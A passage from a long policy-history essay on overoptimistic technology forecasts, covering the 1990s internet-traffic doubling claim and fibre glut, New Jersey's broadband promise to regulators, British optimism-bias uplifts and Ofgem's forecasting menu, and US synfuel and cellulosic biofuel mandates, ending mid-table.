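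Economists also questioned how to measure the decline. Cockburn argued that the usual figures greatly exaggerated it, because they ignored the rising price of research and because some of the new spending would produce drugs only years later. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) reported that productivity had recently begun to rise. By contrast, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about 80-fold over six decades, halving every nine years. At that rate, productivity would have fallen more than fivefold from the approval of insulin to the publication of Nightingale and Martin's paper. But the decline began around 1950, long before gene splicing, and might have been steeper without it.

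The later figures are consistent with the two studies, since a rate of approvals that rises only after twenty years fits a gradual spread. They also suggest that the larger promise was delayed rather than failing outright, though a "revolution in medicine" is too vague to measure the delay in years.

### An exemption with no end date

Scientists were right about insulin and about the hazard of K12 but too optimistic about how quickly medicine would change, so the case is neither a clear success nor a clear failure of promised technology. Companies escaped a federal law on laboratory work, but they still needed FDA approval to sell a drug. If the reassurances had been wrong, people living near the laboratories would have borne much of the risk. The harm from overestimating medical progress fell on others. Nightingale and Martin listed poor investments, misplaced hope and a distraction from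 preventing disease by known means.

Congress had never set a date for reviewing the exemption, so the delays did not put it at risk. Reactor companies had to return to Congress whenever their liability law was due to expire, but genetic engineers had no law to renew, so anyone who wanted to end their exemption had to get a new law passed. The interim bill of 1978 would have created a commission to study the long-term uses of gene splicing, and its sponsors intended Congress to review the rules within about 18 months. The planned review was lost when the bill failed. In 1997, fifteen years after genetically engineered insulin was approved, Cook-Deegan wrote that recombinant DNA research had never come under a statute.

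## Internet traffic claims and telecommunications policy, 1993–2002

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department wrote that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown roughly that fast in 1995 and 1996, but since then it had been doubling about once a year. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and many went bankrupt. The figure influenced investors much more than it did legislation. In 1993, however, New Jersey had loosened its control of telephone prices in return for a promised statewide high-speed network. Unlike the exemption for genetic engineers, this grant came with a delivery date, the end of 2010.

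### Where the 100-day figure came from

The figure came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. In 1997 Inktomi, which sold software for relieving congested networks, published a white paper that quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, as estimating that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) pointed out in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that the Commerce Department relied on that paper. The department's report attributed the estimate to UUNET, but the attribution soon disappeared. A month after the report, the newspaper columnist Curt (1998) described in *Internet Info for Real People* how quotations from it had spread through the media, and repeated the doubling claim as fact.

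The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, also repeated the figure. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal report by Dreazen, found that WorldCom was the only source for either agency. In a 2000 book, Reed Hundt, FCC chairman until 1997, wrote that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. Neither the agencies nor Hundt had measured the traffic, but a government department sounds more credible than a supplier's white paper, so the claim gained authority as it spread.

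Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T's research laboratory during the boom, later concluded that UUNET's staff had mostly been describing capacity, the amount of traffic that lines could carry, rather than actual traffic. Between 1997 and 2001, Odlyzko (2010) wrote, O'Dell and the WorldCom executive John Sidgmore were usually referring to capacity on UUNET's own network alone. Growth in capacity did not show that traffic was growing as fast. At a conference in 1998, Sidgmore more or less acknowledged that UUNET was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When the engineer Bob Lucky asked about the growth of traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the difference.

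This explanation does not entirely clear the company. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, a claim about traffic. Even the capacity claim is doubtful. In early 2001 UUNET advertised enough high-capacity line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. If its capacity had grown eightfold each year, as O'Dell said, the network would have had about one mile of such line at the end of 1994. (Odlyzko's slides give an eighth of a mile, but that counts one year too many.) By 2002 WorldCom officials conceded that traffic had rarely if ever doubled every 100 days, though they denied misleading anyone on purpose.

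### How far the figure was from the measurements

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.5, in a year and almost 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic that doubles once a year grows 8-fold in three years. A company that used the 100-day figure to plan three years ahead would therefore have prepared for about 250 times as much traffic as one that used the true rate of one doubling a year.

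The table starts both series from the same estimate for December 1996.

| December | Odlyzko's estimate of US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The estimates in the middle column come from Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* and are less exact than they look. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the main US internet backbone, which had good public statistics. Private carriers then took over, and most kept their figures secret, so Odlyzko and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, had to extrapolate from whatever individual networks disclosed. On one of these networks, the Swiss academic network SWITCH, traffic on the link from the United States grew by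 88% a year for almost five years. Tripling the link's capacity in December 1998 sped up growth only briefly.

Because the evidence was patchy, Odlyzko used "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. The uncertainty hardly matters here, since even 150% a year gives only a 16-fold increase in three years. Anyone could also have tested the popular claim without private data. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, by the end of 2000 it would have reached about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for every internet user in the world. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

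### Why the correction had little effect

Coffman and Odlyzko published their estimate in October 1998, early enough to warn many investors. Twelve years later, Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. His summary, which Lee (2010) quoted in full in *off-topic*, suggests that the people who knew best kept quiet. Engineers at large carriers could see how much traffic other networks exchanged with theirs, and by the late 1990s they were sure the figure was wrong. Some felt it would be disloyal to embarrass a fellow engineer in public. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, decided not to speak out because customers might conclude that the company was losing market share.

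The false figure was also useful inside companies. At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold each year, and its managers had not heard of the research done in AT&T's laboratory. Odlyzko persuaded them that traffic was roughly doubling each year. This meant AT&T was gaining market share, since its own traffic was growing fourfold, but many of those present seemed disappointed. A unit that appeared to be falling behind could ask head office for more money. Odlyzko concluded that few people were lying but many had incentives to keep top managers deluded.

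Newer engineers had a better excuse for believing the claim. Many worked for small firms whose traffic really had grown very quickly, in one case by a factor of 1,000 in two years, and they assumed that their experience was typical. Other analysts reached conclusions similar to Odlyzko's, which readers might have suspected of bias because he worked for a rival of WorldCom. A joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, based partly on his work, put growth close to 100% a year, and the consultancy RHK put it at about 200%, still far below the popular figure.

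### What the claim changed in policy

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone service to competition, became law before UUNET's 100-day figure appeared in print, so the figure could not have given legislators a sense of urgency. They may have felt some anyway, because they were hearing large promises about an "information superhighway" and traffic was growing extremely fast that year.

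The Clinton administration's framework for electronic commerce followed in July 1997 and held that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid unnecessary regulation, and that nations should not put tariffs on goods and services delivered over the internet. The Commerce Department's report came nine months later, so its growth figure supported a policy the administration had already chosen. The policy did not depend on the figure, because if light regulation suits a network that grows twelvefold in a year, it probably suits one that doubles.

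The figure is more likely to have influenced the Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998, which barred new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress passed the act six months after the Commerce Department's report, but its sponsors had introduced it in March 1997. The figure may have won a few votes. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, long after the figure had been discredited, so the ban's supporters evidently had other reasons.

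Officials with power over a particular company looked for their own evidence. In 1998 competition authorities made MCI sell its internet business before WorldCom could buy the rest of the company, because they feared that WorldCom would carry too large a share of internet traffic. When WorldCom then tried to buy Sprint, the Justice Department gathered traffic statistics from the industry. These were confidential, but Odlyzko thought they were probably the best in existence. So by 2000 the Justice Department probably had the data to refute a figure that another department had published.

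The claim mainly affected investment. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, argued that the supply of fibre could not meet demand because traffic was doubling every three or four months. Dreazen counted more than a dozen companies that built expensive networks because they believed this. The agencies share some responsibility for making the figure seem authoritative, but the former FCC official Kevin Werbach told Dreazen that nobody forced companies to build so many redundant networks.

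### Opportunity New Jersey

New Jersey's deal began with a January 1992 state law that let regulators replace the traditional way of controlling telephone prices. Under the old system, they set prices to cover a company's costs plus a permitted return on its investment, so savings eventually reached customers as lower bills. New Jersey Bell proposed a plan called Opportunity New Jersey, which would let it keep more of the savings and spend them on a modern network. Regulators approved a modified version in May 1993.

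In return for freedom to set its own prices for services that faced competition, the company agreed to freeze the basic residential rate at $8.19 a month through 1999 and to bring forward $1.5 billion of construction. Broadband was to reach its whole territory by the end of 2010. The company would otherwise have finished in 2030, according to *New Jersey Bell Opportunity NJ Broadband Deployment Schedule, 1993*, a copy of the timetable published by New Networks, a critic. The state was therefore promised broadband twenty years sooner, but only the company was in a position to estimate the 2030 date.

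Consumer groups doubted that a price freeze was much of a concession. The Los Angeles Times' *Information Superhighway Revs Up in New Jersey* (1993) quoted critics who thought American telephone companies had overcharged customers by more than $30 billion by keeping basic rates steady while costs fell. The state's consumer advocate, a public office that represents utility customers, appealed, arguing that the starting rates were already too high. The New Jersey Superior Court (1996) upheld the plan. It noted that the company's rates were the lowest in the nation and held that courts should respect the regulators' expertise, especially on predictions, which left the regulators as the main check on the forecast they had accepted.

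The first plan was due to end in late 1999, eleven years before the deadline for the network, so regulators would have to reconsider the grant long before they could judge whether the company had kept its promise. At the end of 1999 the company, by then called Bell Atlantic, asked them to deregulate all its retail services. It made a narrower request in 2001 under its new name, Verizon. The consumer advocate's office responded that Verizon still dominated the market and that most of its would-be competitors were short of cash or bankrupt (Peretz, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Initial Brief*). In 2003 regulators approved a second plan and kept the 2010 deadline.

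Bell Atlantic (1999) reported investing $4.2 billion in New Jersey since 1993, and its fibre mileage rose by 55% between 1995 and 1998. But in 1997 the consumer advocate complained that the company had connected suburban business parks and large corporations but had no specific plans for poor residents of the largest cities, according to Benton's *Ten Years Ago... Critics Say New Jersey Phone Plan Shuns Poor* (2007). Fibre for ordinary homes came mostly after 2005, when Verizon set out to reach 70 communities within the year. The president of its New Jersey business described this as part of a growth strategy that was making cable companies nervous (*Verizon will spend 200M to roll out fiber optic network* (2005)). Competition from cable may have done more to bring fibre to these towns than the company's 1993 promise.

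### How the regulator settled it

In March 2012 regulators ordered Verizon to explain why they should not find that it had missed the deadline. Verizon replied that broadband reached more than 99% of the state's census blocks, so it had kept its commitment. Much of this broadband was DSL, a slower service over copper telephone wire. Some rural residents had neither fibre nor cable, and told regulators that their DSL connections often failed.

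Verizon and the staff of the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities negotiated a settlement, which the board approved in April 2014. The board's *In the Matter of Verizon New Jersey, Inc.'s Alleged Failure to Comply* (2014) sets out the terms. Verizon had to extend broadband to a census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, if at least 35 customers there asked for it. Each customer had to have no access to cable broadband or 4G wireless, sign up for a year and pay a $100 deposit. Verizon could use any technology, including wireless, and had to match only the speed of the slowest DSL it then sold. The settlement included no fine or refund. About 63% of the individuals who sent comments opposed it.

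The dispute was about what the company had promised. Opponents remembered a promise of fibre, with good reason. In December 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *New Jersey May Become 1st All Fiber Optic State* announced that the company would replace its entire network with fibre by 2010. A year later the company's president was boasting about the plan's boldness, and in 1996 the court also described the aim as a fibre-optic network. But the board held that its 1993 order had never required fibre. The order defined broadband as supporting data rates "up to" 45 megabits per second "and higher", which sets no minimum. The definition also gave high-definition video and two-way video as examples of what customers would be able to use, a more practical test that the slowest DSL would have struggled to pass.

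Opponents also overstated part of their case. Some commenters believed that customers had paid a special surcharge for the network, and a campaigning group estimated overcharges of $15 billion to $16 billion. The board answered that there had never been a surcharge, or any rate increase or tax break dedicated to the project. Verizon added that it had not raised its basic rate between 1985 and 2008, while American consumer prices doubled. These are strong replies to the surcharge claim, but they don't show whether customers would have paid less under the old system, because nobody kept an account of what the looser regulation was worth to the company.

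The consumer advocate appealed again, complaining in New Jersey Division of Rate Counsel's *Appellant Rate Counsel's Reply Brief* (2015) that nobody had told it about the settlement talks and that the board had held no hearing on the facts. Later a county and 17 towns won a separate settlement that required Verizon to maintain its copper lines and bring fibre to certain places, according to Speed Matters' *New Jersey towns reach settlement with Verizon*, an article on a trade union's website. The board had recognised in 1993 that the plan rested on assumptions about technology and markets, and 21 years later that caution helped the company avoid being held to the more ambitious reading of its promise.

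### Forecasts to investors and forecasts to legislators

American securities law gives cautions of this kind a formal role. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in December 1995, over President Clinton's veto. Its supporters argued that investors sued whenever a share price fell, and that companies had become afraid to publish forecasts. Under the act's "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, investors generally cannot win damages over a missed forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even if the warnings were inadequate, investors must prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false.

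The safe harbour does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public or the figures in its financial statements, and it does not stop the government from suing. It also covers only statements about the future, so an executive could have used it for a prediction that traffic would keep doubling every 100 days, but not for a claim that traffic was already doubling at that rate. The 100-day claim was often a statement about current growth, although people repeated it mainly for what it implied about the years ahead.

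A company that gives the same forecast to a legislature has fewer duties. Lying under oath is perjury, and since 1996 a federal statute has made it a crime to knowingly deceive Congress about a material fact in a committee's investigation or review. Neither law covers a forecast that the company sincerely believes, even a careless one. The company does not have to correct the forecast when circumstances change or list the reasons it might be wrong. Rivals harmed by the resulting law usually cannot sue under antitrust law, because the Supreme Court decided in 1961 that lobbying is protected even when it is deceptive.

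There are good reasons for the difference, since people have a constitutional right to petition the government, and legislators can question a witness in person, which few shareholders can do. But a shareholder who reads the warnings can sell, while a telephone customer in Hopewell Township could not opt out of New Jersey's bargain. A promise written into a regulator's order, as in New Jersey, is in principle easier to enforce than testimony, but it still needs a test that the company could clearly fail, such as a minimum speed or a named technology.

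### The collapse and the unused fibre

By 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, according to the research firm TeleGeography. The price of network capacity had fallen by an average of 65% a year over the previous two years, to about an eighth of its earlier level. Global Crossing, XO Communications, 360networks and many others had filed for bankruptcy. WorldCom followed in July 2002, after admitting to accounting irregularities that eventually totalled billions of dollars. Level 3 survived, but its shares had lost more than 95% of their value.

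The 2.7% figure somewhat exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre, so a sensible builder lays spare strands. Equipment makers had also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, which multiplied its capacity and left others idle. If traffic had kept doubling each year and capacity per strand had stayed the same, the network would have filled up in a little over five years. But capacity per strand kept rising, and some of the fibre stayed unused for much longer.

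Shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses, along with employees who lost their jobs. Taxpayers had guaranteed little of the investment, so they avoided the kind of bill a reactor accident could have brought. Internet users gained from the low prices. During the 2000s, Google and other companies with heavy traffic bought or leased unused fibre cheaply, and online video came to use much of the capacity that investors had paid for. Supporters of present spending on AI data centres sometimes cite this as a reassuring precedent, although computer chips do not stay useful for decades as buried fibre does.

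## British rules for correcting promoters' forecasts, from 2003

In the early 2000s, Britain introduced two standard methods of correcting forecasts, something New Jersey's regulators had lacked for telephone companies. The Treasury began adding a percentage to the estimated cost of public projects, based on how far similar projects had overrun. The energy regulator, Ofgem, offered network companies terms under which each would earn the most by forecasting its spending honestly. The Treasury still uses its method, but Ofgem dropped its own after companies' forecasts kept turning out too high.

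### The Treasury's uplift

In 2001 the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald was studying two decades of large public projects for the Treasury. A minister's written answer in Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament, lists the main fields as defence, energy, health, IT, prisons and transport. Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) compared early estimates for 50 projects with their final cost and duration. The Treasury's guidance sorts projects into six types, so the average for each type is based on only about eight projects.

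The 2003 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, the government's manual for judging spending proposals, was the first with an explicit correction for optimism. Until then, appraisers had often allowed for optimism by using a high discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits. But a high rate penalises every distant benefit, even one that has been carefully estimated. The new edition cut the rate from 6% to 3.5% and dealt with optimism separately.

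The correction, called an optimism-bias uplift, is a standard percentage added to a promoter's estimate of cost or time because such estimates are usually too low. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives the percentages for departments to use when they have no better evidence of their own.

| Project type | Starting uplift on capital cost | Uplift to aim for by contract award | Starting uplift on duration |
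|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% | 54% |

The starting figures are averages from past projects, not worst cases, so equipment and development projects had cost an average of three times their early estimates. The equipment and development category is the closest match for an untried technology because it covers manufactured equipment, software and "leading edge projects".

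In the Treasury's example, a health authority estimates that a specialist hospital, a non-standard building, will cost £100 million. It first adds the full 51% uplift, which gives £151 million, and can then lower the uplift by showing that it has dealt with known causes of overruns. The authority considers only contractors who have built such hospitals before, uses a proven design, and has researched both demand and the site. The problems it has avoided account for 15% of past overruns. Weak business cases account for another 23%, and the authority has dealt with two fifths of that problem, or about 9% of past overruns. The uplift shrinks by about a quarter, from 51% to 39%, and the estimate falls to £139 million, plus £0.9 million for the precautions. If the authority has every risk under control when it signs the contract, the uplift falls to 4% and the estimate to £104 million, plus the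 cost of precautions.

The Treasury wants clear, independently checked evidence for each reduction in the uplift. Such evidence is hard to provide for new technology. In equipment and development projects, the degree of innovation and problems with technology account for 35% of the cost overrun. A developer who eliminated every other cause would still face a 70% uplift.

The method offers much less help with benefits, which are what promises about new technology are mostly about. Mott MacDonald lacked the data to recommend a percentage adjustment for benefits that fall short, or for most running costs. The Treasury instead tells appraisers to work out how far the benefits could fall before a proposal stopped being worthwhile, and how likely such a fall is. For example, a project that costs £100 million and promises £150 million of benefits would break even if a third of the benefits never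 appeared.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, has two explanations for low cost estimates, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) presents as separate models. In the first, planners are sincerely too optimistic because they focus on the details of their own project and neglect how similar ones turned out. In the second, planners know the likely cost and understate it to win approval.

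The best evidence that forecasts can be too optimistic without being dishonest comes from people with little to gain by misleading anyone. In a 1994 psychology experiment, students predicted on average that they would finish their theses in 34 days, but they took 56. Forecasters can correct for this optimism by finding a group of similar past projects, measuring how far the forecasts for those projects missed, and adjusting the new estimate by that amount.

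The evidence for deliberate understatement is less direct. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than estimated. Estimates had not improved in 70 years, although honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. Some British planners also told interviewers that they often knew a budget was too low, but that a higher one would reduce the chance of national funding.

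The interviews show that some people understate costs on purpose, but the statistics do not show how many. An honest planner may never see the pattern because they work on only a few large projects in a career. Selection can also produce overruns without bias or deceit. Even if estimates are too high as often as they are too low, ministers who approve the projects that look cheapest will tend to pick those whose costs were underestimated.

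An uplift corrects well for honest optimism but poorly for deceit. Suppose ministers will approve a hospital only if the corrected estimate is below £140 million. A promoter who knows that ministers will add 51% can submit an estimate of £92 million, which the uplift raises to about £139 million. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts the same problem for a legislature that subtracts a fixed amount from every report. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore look for ways to change promoters' incentives as well as their methods.

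*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) gave the Department for Transport percentages to add to cost estimates, depending on how much risk of overrun it would accept. For a rail project, the addition was 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for a four-in-five chance. Consultants soon applied these figures to a planned Edinburgh tram line. They raised the promoter's estimate of £320 million, which already included a contingency, to £400 million for a four-in-five chance. The city opened a single shortened line in 2014 for £776 million, and inflation explains only part of the difference. The correction was far too small, though one project is a poor test of a method that allows for one in five exceeding its budget.

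In 2013 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reviewed its own past reports and found that promoters' over-optimism had persisted despite Treasury guidance on it. The uplifts may still have been right, because they correct an estimate after the promoter has made it. A proper test would compare corrected estimates with final costs.

The Treasury's method remains in place. *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2026) has a section on optimism bias, and the Treasury still publishes generic percentages for departments without better data. The Department for Transport has its own rules. Its *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires some uplift even when planners have identified the risks well. The department has also commissioned new research on overruns, which De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues reviewed for it in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021).

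### Ofgem's menu

Ofgem decides how much Britain's energy network companies may charge, because they are monopolies. Every few years it sets each company a spending allowance and lets it keep part of any saving. This gives a company a reason to forecast more spending than it needs, because it can then spend less than its allowance and present the difference as efficiency. When Ofgem first proposed a remedy in June 2004, it warned that underspending might reflect forecasting error rather than efficiency, especially where a company had justified its plans poorly (Ofgem 2004).

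The 14 local electricity networks wanted to invest £5.8 billion between 2005 and 2010, about 50% more than in the previous five years. PB Power, Ofgem's engineering consultants, thought £5.2 billion was enough. Ofgem offered the companies a menu instead of imposing the lower figure. The higher a company's forecast, the larger its allowance would be, but the smaller the share of any saving it would keep.

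The table shows nine results from the matrix in Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004), for a network that PB Power thought needed £100 million. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

| | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Company's share of any saving or overrun | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | +2.5 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
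| Result if it spends 100 | +4.5 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Result if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | −7.4 |

If a company expects to spend £100 million and forecasts that amount, it will spend £5 million less than its allowance and keep 40% of the saving, or £2 million. The fixed payment of £2.5 million brings its gain to £4.5 million. If it forecasts £120 million instead, it will save £10 million and keep £3 million, but the fixed payment is only £0.6 million, so it gains £3.6 million. If it forecasts £140 million, it will also keep £3 million but must pay £2.4 million, so it gains £0.6 million.

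A company that expects to spend £120 million loses least by forecasting that amount. It then exceeds its allowance by £10 million and bears £3 million of the overrun, which a fixed payment reduces to £2.4 million. If it forecasts £100 million, it exceeds its allowance by £15 million and bears 40% of that, or £6 million, which a larger fixed payment reduces to £3.5 million. If it forecasts £140 million, it bears only £1 million of the overrun but must also pay £2.4 million, for a loss of £3.4 million. A company that expects to spend £140 million also loses least by forecasting that amount.

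In each row the best result is the one where the forecast matches the spending. Lower spending also improves the result in every column, so the company still has a reason to cut costs after making its forecast. The forecast binds the company to the terms it chooses, unlike a firm's assurances to a legislature.

The penalty for a modest exaggeration was very small, however. A company that forecast £110 million and spent £100 million would gain £4.3 million, only £0.2 million less than with an honest forecast. The loss grew roughly with the square of the error, so a company whose forecast was *e* percentage points too high would lose about *e*²/400 percent of the consultants' estimate.

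The company could gain far more by changing the consultants' estimate. If it persuaded them that it needed £110 million, and forecast the same amount, its allowance would be £115.5 million. If it then spent £100 million, it would gain about £9 million, twice the reward for an honest forecast.

### Why Ofgem replaced it

Early on, companies with some of the largest gaps between their forecasts and PB Power's estimates asked to remove items from their forecasts. Ofgem welcomed this as a sign that the scheme was making them reconsider. Western Power Distribution, whose forecasts matched PB Power's figures, received a 40% share, while EDF, whose forecasts were 22% higher, received 29%.

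By 2008 the companies' consultants were arguing about the design of the rules. Frontier Economics, working for CE Electric, wanted larger rewards for low forecasts. NERA's *Review of Frontier on IQI* (2008), written for EDF, called Frontier's evidence cursory. Each consultancy took the position that suited its client, since CE Electric's forecasts in 2004 had been only 3% above PB Power's estimate.

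Ofgem later extended the menu from investment to total spending and renamed it the Information Quality Incentive, as Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) describes. The water regulator, Ofwat, also adopted menus. But Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reported that companies' forecasts for the price controls that began between 2013 and 2015 had exceeded their expected spending by 1% to 23%, depending on the group of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could be real efficiency. No comparable companies had made forecasts without the menu, so the figures cannot show whether it reduced exaggeration.

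Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gives several reasons for dropping the scheme. The most serious is that Ofgem's view of costs depended partly on what companies told it, so a company might gain more by influencing that view than it lost through the menu. Companies may also have preferred a high forecast because they feared overspending more than they valued extra profit. The menu was hard to explain inside a company, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies based forecasters' pay on the accuracy of their forecasts.

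Opinion outside Ofgem was divided. Utility Week (2019), a trade magazine, reported that the consumer group Citizens Advice supported the change and that researchers at the University of Exeter had accused companies of inflating their forecasts to exploit the menu. SP Energy Networks accepted that the menu had flaws but wanted to improve it. Frontier Economics later told New Zealand's electricity networks that the menu had led companies to put more effort into accurate forecasting. That may be true, but effort is easier to observe than accuracy, and the networks had commissioned the advice.

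Under the replacement, a company's share of savings depends on how well Ofgem can estimate the company's costs independently. In 2019 Ofgem planned a 50% share for costs it could check independently, for example against past spending or competitive bids, and 15% for the rest. A company with equal amounts of each would keep 32.5% of any saving. This limits the profit from an inflated forecast but does not reward an honest one, so Ofgem added a Business Plan Incentive. It rewarded companies whose cost forecasts were below an independent benchmark, and charged companies 10% of any poorly justified costs that Ofgem removed from their plans.

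The economics consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that in the price controls starting in 2026, companies bear 39% of any overrun in gas transmission and 50% in gas distribution. The Business Plan Incentive now raises or lowers the return that a company's shareholders may earn. Critics of the menu had complained of inflated forecasts, but Oxera's *BPI incentives at the RIIO-GD3 DD* (2025) complains that the draft rules rewarded companies for promising low costs even if they could not achieve them. Oxera was working for Northern Gas Networks, which stood to lose £21 million of its reward when Ofgem corrected an error. The objection still has some force, because a gas distribution company that promises costs lower than it can achieve must bear half of its overrun but may keep the reward.

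### What each method needs

Calculating an uplift requires a record of many finished projects like the new one. Such records exist for hospitals and roads, which are built every year, but not for a first-of-a-kind technology, as American officials found when they had to forecast the output of new biofuels. A department can widen the comparison to all "leading edge" projects, but the average is then a less reliable guide to any one of them.

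The menu needs a result that both sides can measure, such as money spent, and a regulator's estimate that the company cannot influence. It also works better when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. A network company cannot move its cables to another country, and it must return to Ofgem at the next review, when officials can compare its forecast with its spending. In 2004 Ofgem warned that it would make this comparison, and said that customers should not pay twice for work a company had put off. A start-up that wants a single change in the law may never need to come back, and may no longer exist when its deadline arrives.

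New Jersey's telephone company was in a position much more like that of a British network. If there had been a clear test of completion, regulators could have offered the company more freedom over prices for promising an early date and less for promising a late one, and tied payments to when it actually finished.

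## Fuels required by law before they were produced, 1980–2025

Twice in three decades, the US Congress set production targets for fuels that nobody was yet making in commercial quantities. In 1980 it offered public money to companies that would build plants to turn coal and shale into substitutes for oil and gas. In 2007 it ordered oil refiners to buy fuel made from straw, wood and grass. Output fell far short both times. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to forecast production of the 2007 fuels every year, and after several large errors it began to reduce producers' estimates by the amount that earlier ones had been too high.

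### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to help private companies finance plants, after oil prices had jumped twice in about six years. The law set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress allotted the programme $88 billion, with just under $20 billion available immediately.

The economist Hans Landsberg, in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, called the first target of 500,000 barrels a day wholly unrealistic. Meeting it would have taken ten plants, each producing 50,000 barrels a day and costing $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and nobody had built one. The Congressional Research Service (1983) told legislators that producing 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. According to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*,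 the corporation's first two contracts covered 9,500 barrels a day, about 2% of the target.

Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies that had counted on expensive oil withdrew. Congress dropped the production target in late 1984 and cut the corporation's funds by nearly half. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law closing the corporation in April 1986.

The largest loss came from the Great Plains project in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the plant had met its performance criteria for commercial operation. But energy prices were lower than forecast, too low for the plant to make money, and its owners defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan that the Department of Energy had guaranteed.

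Taxpayers avoided larger losses because much of the other support was in price guarantees, which cost the government nothing until a plant delivered fuel. Landsberg thought Congress should have made learning how to produce the fuels the goal, because a production deadline gave the corporation a reason to favour volume over research.

### The 2007 requirement

Most American ethanol comes from corn starch, which is easy to turn into sugar and ferment. Cellulosic biofuel comes from tougher plant material, such as stalks, wood chips and switchgrass. This material is cheap and does not compete directly with food, but it is much harder to break down. In 2007, when no company was making the fuel on a commercial scale, Congress required 100 million gallons for 2010, 250 million for 2011 and 500 million for 2012, rising to 16 billion in 2022.

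These volumes assumed rapid technical progress and guaranteed customers to whoever achieved it, because refiners and fuel importers had to buy their share. A refiner proves compliance by handing in credits, one for each gallon of fuel, adjusted for energy content. Producers generate the credits when they make the fuel, and selling them provides a subsidy that does not appear in the federal budget.

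Congress did allow for a shortfall in production. By the end of each November, EPA had to project how much cellulosic fuel the industry would produce the following year, starting from an estimate by the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). If the projection was below the volume in the law, EPA had to lower the requirement to match it. How much refiners had to pay therefore depended on the accuracy of EPA's forecast.

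EPA at first expected Cello Energy, of Alabama, to supply 70 million of the 100 million gallons required for 2010. In 2009 a jury ordered the company to pay millions of dollars for defrauding investors, according to Scientific American's *Biofuel Fraud Case Could Leave the EPA Running on Fumes*. The company's owner denied fraud. One investor, Parsons & Whittemore, had put in $2.5 million, and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures had put $10 million into a plant meant to turn wood chips and hay into diesel, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. These investments were not a reliable sign that anyone had tested the process. The New Republic's *How Big A Deal Is The Alabama Biofuel Scandal?* suggested that EPA had not properly checked the company's claims either.

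According to *Diminishing Expectations*, an article from the sustainable-development think tank IISD, EPA had also expected a large share of the fuel to come from a second company, Range Fuels. In early 2010 the agency cut that year's requirement from 100 million gallons to 6.5 million, or 5.0 million gallons of actual fuel after adjusting for energy content.

| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | EIA's estimate | EPA's projection | Output |
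|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
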